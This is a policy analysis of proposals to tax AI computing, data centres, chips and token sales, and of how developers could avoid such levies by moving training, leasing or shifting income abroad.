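The white paper suggests applying the minimum to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. The minimum would also apply to any site that provides more than half of its services to a single customer, if that customer spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services. Anthropic would easily meet the spending threshold, but it could still avoid the minimum by renting less than half of each site from smaller operators.

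The white paper leaves foreign data centres that serve American customers for "further consideration", adding that the answer should take into account America's lead in advanced data centres and the other barriers to moving. But it would tax services sold to American customers from data centres in space. If the operator claimed to be foreign, the customers would have to withhold tax from their payments. Blue Origin and SpaceX have proposed millions of such data centres, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026).

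The same method could work for a data centre in Canada. A laboratory that paid a Canadian operator $190 million for the training run considered earlier would withhold $5.7 million at 3 per cent, the same as the levy at home. But the laboratory could have a foreign subsidiary pay the bill out of foreign income, so that no American taxpayer made a payment.

On 23 October, Wyden released a discussion draft that would tax data-centre operators and end several tax breaks for data centres, including research credits, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). The announcement gives no rate and does not mention foreign data centres.

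Representative Andrea Salinas's bill has the same limit. It would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres of more than 1 megawatt, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That comes to about $96 a year for an H100-equivalent in Texas and nothing for one in Toronto.

### Four levies that ignore where the chips are

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from water fees to public ownership. Some of these, along with some that other people have proposed, do not depend on where the computing takes place, and they fall into four groups.

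| Levy | Who pays | What the tax authority must measure | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a country's own developers, wherever they train | Developers based in the country | Their computing worldwide, including rented chips | Start the company abroad, or train through a foreign partner |
| On AI services sold to the country's customers | Developers everywhere, and customers through higher prices | Sales, by the customer's location | Sign the contract abroad, or use a free model |
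| On chips when they are made or sold | Chip companies at first, then their customers | The number of chips and their price or performance | Keep old chips for longer, or buy from an untaxed maker |
| On building data centres abroad | The country's own companies | Who owns or controls each foreign site | Rent from a foreign owner |

A levy on a country's own developers is residence-based, so an American laboratory would owe the same amount for a training run in Texas or Norway. Its audited accounts and cloud bills would show what it had paid for chips abroad, but American officials could not enter a Norwegian data centre to check how it had used them.

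The laboratory could also hand the training to someone else. If it owned 40 per cent of a company in the Gulf that trained the model and licensed it back, the laboratory itself would have done no training. The law would therefore have to consider who controls a project, as the white paper does for large companies that finance or guarantee a data centre without owning it.

Existing American rules make it hard for an established company to escape by reincorporating abroad, but they don't stop a founder from starting the next company in Singapore. In *Position*, a paper in favour of taxing AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) concede that innovative firms tend to move towards lower taxes. The main study they cite, by Akcigit and colleagues, is about where inventors move, so it is indirect evidence about firms. It may still matter for AI, because a frontier laboratory depends heavily on a few researchers.

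Training could also shift abroad without any company relocating. With a 30 per cent US levy, a training run that costs a French laboratory $190 million would cost an American one $247 million. If the French laboratory used the difference to charge less, it could win customers and train more, just as a foreign steel mill gains from a European carbon price.

### Charging at the chip factory

A levy collected from chipmakers works somewhat like the issuance principle for shares, because the buyer can't avoid it by using the chip in another country. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, so there would be few taxpayers to audit.

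The United States would find it harder to collect such a levy alone, because companies can avoid an import tariff by installing their chips elsewhere. Ramzanali's list also includes an export fee. If the fee matched the tariff, buyers in Texas and Toronto would pay the same for chips that passed through the United States. But TSMC can ship chips straight from Taiwan to Toronto, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Taiwan could collect the levy more easily if it were willing.

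A 30 per cent levy on a $25,000 chip is $7,500, or 21 cents an hour if the chip runs continuously for four years. At that rate, the levy on a training run of 69 million chip-hours would be about $15 million, compared with $57 million under a 30 per cent levy on the cost of renting the chips. The chip levy would have to be about $29,000 per chip, more than the chip's price, to raise the same amount from the run.

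The levy would also apply equally to a hospital's chips and a frontier laboratory's, because the manufacturer doesn't know how a chip will be used. Owners of chips already installed would pay nothing, and those chips would become more valuable. If a company such as Google designs chips for its own use and doesn't sell them, the authority would need to base the levy on performance instead of price.

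### President Trump's threat

On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, saying that without such a policy "China will take all of them" (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). His one example was a company planning to build in Finland. Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion across four sites there (Stan 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*).

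Bragg reports that Trump did not say whether he would rely on powers he already has or seek legislation from Congress, which alone can impose federal taxes. Stan found that the White House's summary of the briefing repeated Trump's remarks, but that none of its releases that day set out a policy. Three days later, Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) reported that Trump had still not explained how he would enforce the tax or whether it would cover data centres that American companies only lease.

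Companies could avoid a tax on building data centres abroad by leasing them instead. For example, the developer Zerra DC has proposed a data centre in Queensland with Anthropic as its main long-term tenant. Anthropic would not owe the tax, because Zerra would do the building. Extending the tax to leases would close this gap, but it would also cover much of the computing that American companies use to serve foreign customers.

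Combined with a levy at home, a penalty for building abroad would add to the one-off cost of leaving, as Sweden's charge on money that investors moved offshore did. On the earlier estimate, a penalty of about $510 million on a 100 MW foreign site would cancel the gain from escaping a 3 per cent levy on receipts.

The penalty would also fall on sites that companies build for reasons other than avoiding tax, such as complying with data laws or having a backup. In response to Trump, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, stressed the need for backup sites and said his government still wanted the investment. Foreign developers would not pay the penalty, so they could take over the sites that American companies gave up.

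### Why tax services and not computing?

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that a government looking for revenue should tax the AI services people consume, not the computing businesses use. They rely on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. A tax on something used in production can lead firms to choose a more wasteful method, while a tax on the finished product does not affect that choice.

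Suppose a firm can do a job with $100 of computing or $110 of labour. A 20 per cent compute levy raises the cost of computing to $120, so the firm uses labour. The economy spends an extra $10 on the job and the government collects no levy. A 20 per cent tax on the finished product would apply whichever method the firm used, so the firm would keep using computing, the cheaper one.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes if AI develops much further. In their analysis, taxes on consumption work well even after AI has replaced most labour, as long as people still consume most of what the economy makes. But if autonomous AI systems used a growing share of output for their own purposes, taxes on human consumption would miss that share, so governments would need to tax compute and other AI capital directly. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which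 people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent.

They treat chipmakers separately. If a chipmaker earns monopoly profits, a tax on the part above a normal return need not discourage investment. A fixed charge per chip differs because the company would owe it even on chips that earned only a normal return.

The case against taxing compute is strong if the aim is revenue, but it has little bearing on a levy meant to slow dangerous training, because that levy is intended to reduce training. Korinek and Lockwood say they do not analyse taxes meant to steer behaviour or reduce the risks of AI development, though their summary of standard tax theory includes taxing activities that harm other people.

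### Token taxes

In March 2026, Irwin and colleagues proposed putting Korinek and Lockwood's advice into practice with a percentage surcharge on the tokens a customer buys, payable to the country where the customer is. At 10 per cent, a developer that billed $1 would owe 10 cents. Business customers would be exempt, and so would AI companies below a revenue threshold.

Much of their paper is about checking the number of tokens. A developer could report fewer tokens to the tax authority than it billed, or hide the tokens the model uses while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the reports against their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system itself. They admit that researchers have not yet solved the first two steps, so for now the tax would need full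 inspections.

This problem may be smaller than they suggest. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, the authority mainly needs to see invoices, as it does for any sales tax. A company that runs a freely available model on its own chips and bills nobody is harder to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies.

A fixed charge per token would be much harder to keep at a sensible level. The commentator Dave Friedman says that prices per token have been falling about 200-fold a year, according to a summary of his argument in Wossnig (2026), *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. At that pace, a 10-cent charge on tokens that cost $1 would be 20 times their price a year later. Representative Greg Casar's bill of August 2026 would tie its token tax rate to the unemployment rate, according to Leddy.

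Friedman also objects that a tax on American providers would subsidise foreign ones. The objection is correct if only American companies pay the tax. It doesn't apply to a tax on every sale to an American customer, because a Chinese provider would owe the same percentage.

### Training that has nothing to sell yet

A tax on sales removes most of the reason to move. If a developer sells $100 million of subscriptions in France, a 10 per cent French tax costs it $10 million whether it trained the model in Texas, Finland or France.

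A tax on sales to domestic consumers also does little to discourage training. A developer might expect a $190 million training run to bring in $600 million of sales. If a quarter of those sales are to consumers in the country with the tax, a 10 per cent rate costs the developer $15 million over the following years. A 30 per cent levy on the run's computing costs would cost it $57 million immediately, even if the model fails.

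If the developer keeps the model to itself, perhaps using it to write code or help design its successor, there are no sales to tax. A token tax would therefore collect nothing from powerful models that nobody outside the company has seen, and a government worried about those models would learn nothing about them from the tax.

Irwin and colleagues compare their proposed token tax with a tax on the operations a model uses. If a developer halves the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, it pays half as much under a tax on operations and the same under a token tax. They see the unchanged token tax bill as an advantage because the value to the customer hasn't changed, but it is a drawback for a government that wants less computing.

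### A border charge on training compute

A country that taxes training could try to charge foreign models for theirs, as CBAM charges foreign steel for its emissions. The charge on each token would be

charge = (r × C) / N − F

where r is the home levy per operation, C the number of operations used to train the model, N the number of tokens the model will sell worldwide and F any similar levy already paid abroad, per token.

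The home levy on a foreign model trained with 10^26 operations would be $57 million. If the model will sell 100 trillion tokens and has paid no levy abroad, the charge is 57 cents per million tokens, which adds about 11 per cent to a price of $5 per million. If customers in the country with the levy buy 20 trillion of the tokens, they or the developer pay $11.4 million.

A developer that trained the same model at home would pay the full $57 million, so training abroad still saves $45.6 million. Steel is different because every tonne sold in Europe has its own emissions, so a mill that moves abroad to supply Europe saves nothing on those tonnes. A developer, by contrast, trains a model once and can sell it in every country.

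The government could close the gap by refunding the levy on the 80 per cent of tokens that the home developer sells abroad. Both developers would then pay $11.4 million, but the refund would raise the same legal doubts as a refund on steel exports. It would also cut the levy on a training run at home by four-fifths, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to discourage training.

Alternatively, the government could demand the full $57 million from any developer that wants to enter its market. A company that expected to earn only $40 million there would stay out. If five countries did the same, a developer would owe $285 million for one training run unless each country gave credit for what the others had charged.

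Nobody knows N in advance, either. If officials assume 100 trillion tokens and a better model replaces this one after 40 trillion, the charge recovers only 40 per cent of the intended amount. Officials could correct the bill later, but a small foreign developer might have closed by then.

### What the charge would miss

An inspector can measure the fuel that enters a steel mill but can't tell from a finished AI model exactly how many operations went into it, so would need the developer's records or access to the data centre. For developers that refuse to provide either, the government could set a high default, as the EU does for steel. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, a default of 3 × 10^26 would triple the charge to $1.71 per million tokens, which would encourage the developer to open its records. But a developer that had used 10^27 operations would prefer the default.

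The charge also covers only the run that produced the model, not the research and experiments behind it. A 30 per cent home levy on all of Anthropic's research computing, roughly $5.9 billion for half a year, would cost the company almost $1.8 billion. A border charge on one run would recover at most $57 million of that from a laboratory abroad. Officials could count a share of the research towards each model's charge, but they would have to decide how much of a failed experiment to assign to each product.

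Reused models raise a similar problem. A developer might train a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and adapt it into five products. If every product carried the full levy on the base model, the developer would pay it five times, or $228 million instead of $45.6 million. If the developer could choose which product carried the levy, it would pick one sold mainly abroad, which would be another form of resource shuffling.

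Developers can also distil a model, which means training a smaller one to imitate a larger one's answers. If the smaller model took 10^24 operations to train, its levy would be $570,000, 1 per cent of the levy on the larger model. A rule could add the larger model's operations to the smaller one's. But a company that distilled a rival's model by buying its answers would not know how the rival had trained it.

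Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model free, so there is no import price to which officials could add a charge. They could charge local companies that sell access to such a model, but could not easily charge a firm that runs it on its own machines. This is a large gap. Wossnig reports that Chinese open-weight models led the download charts by early 2026, and cites one venture investor's estimate that about four in five start-ups using open-weight models built on a Chinese one.

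### Moving the income and leaving the servers

An AI company can also avoid a tax on sales or profit without moving its chips. Wossnig simulates how this might work in a country like Britain that buys most of its AI from a foreign owner. The owner charges its British operation a licence fee, which the operation deducts from its taxable profit. In the simulation, the fee grows to about 13 per cent of national output, and corporate tax collects almost nothing from it.

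A 10 per cent tax on AI revenue earned in Britain collects 3.7 per cent of output, even if the share of computing located in Britain falls from 100 to 20 per cent. Wossnig acknowledges that this follows from how the tax is defined, because it applies to revenue earned in Britain wherever the servers are.

Next, Wossnig lets the owner change where it books its income. Under the full set of taxes, an owner that can easily do this reduces the government's revenue from about 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output, a fall of 30 per cent. The owner also has more money to invest in Britain, so foreign ownership of the country's capital rises from 34 to 48 per cent. These figures depend on an assumed profit margin for AI and on estimates of profit shifting in other industries, so they are illustrations, not forecasts.

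Suppose a bank buys £10 million of AI services for its staff in London. A 10 per cent tax raises £1 million if the bank's London office signs the contract, but if its Dublin office signs and shares the service with London, the invoice records a sale in Ireland. Britain could tax the service according to where the staff use it, but it would then need records of use as well as invoices.

### Treaties and retaliation

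Britain could instead withhold tax from the licence fee as it leaves the country. Wossnig tests a rate of 30 per cent but notes that tax treaties cap what a country may withhold. Britain would have to renegotiate those treaties or accept a lower rate. Treaties could also limit a withholding tax on payments to foreign data centres if it counted as a tax on income.

Taxes on revenue partly avoid this problem. Britain already charges 2 per cent on some digital companies' revenue from British users. But most of the companies that pay such taxes are American, and Irwin and colleagues recall that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to drop the taxes. A country might well be worse off if it raised £500 million from an AI tax but lost £1 billion of exports to a tariff. The United States would risk less retaliation by taxing revenue from its own customers, since most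 of the providers are American.

### Could a few countries act together?

Irwin and colleagues suggest that a coalition of willing countries would be harder to threaten than a single country. They cite the EU, which passed its AI Act despite American opposition. Europe also has many AI customers, which a coalition needs if it taxes AI services.

A coalition that taxes computing needs members with a large share of the world's chips, which in practice means including the United States. With China left out, the chip-market formula used earlier gave a leakage rate of 26 per cent for an American levy and 64 per cent for a small country's. If countries with half of the remaining chips joined the United States, the rate would fall to 15 per cent. A coalition of every country except the United States and China would have a rate of 59 per cent, only slightly lower than the rate for a small country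 acting alone. The formula covers only leakage through chip prices, but American membership would be similarly important for leakage through companies' choices of where to build.

American membership looks unlikely. Stan reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to work on "joint guard rails" for AI, without giving details. At the same briefing, Trump said he would join an AI project with Australia, India and Japan only on a limited basis because he wanted to keep the industry at home. Allies that hope to attract American data centres have little reason to help enforce an American levy if Washington is also threatening to tax those data centres. Eleven European governments had fewer such conflicts and still never agreed on their tax on financial transactions.

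Countries could agree on how to measure training before they agreed on a tax. A common standard for recording operations, with inspectors each country trusted, would make it easier to enforce both a levy on developers' worldwide computing and a border charge. The countries with the largest data centres would first have to admit the inspectors.
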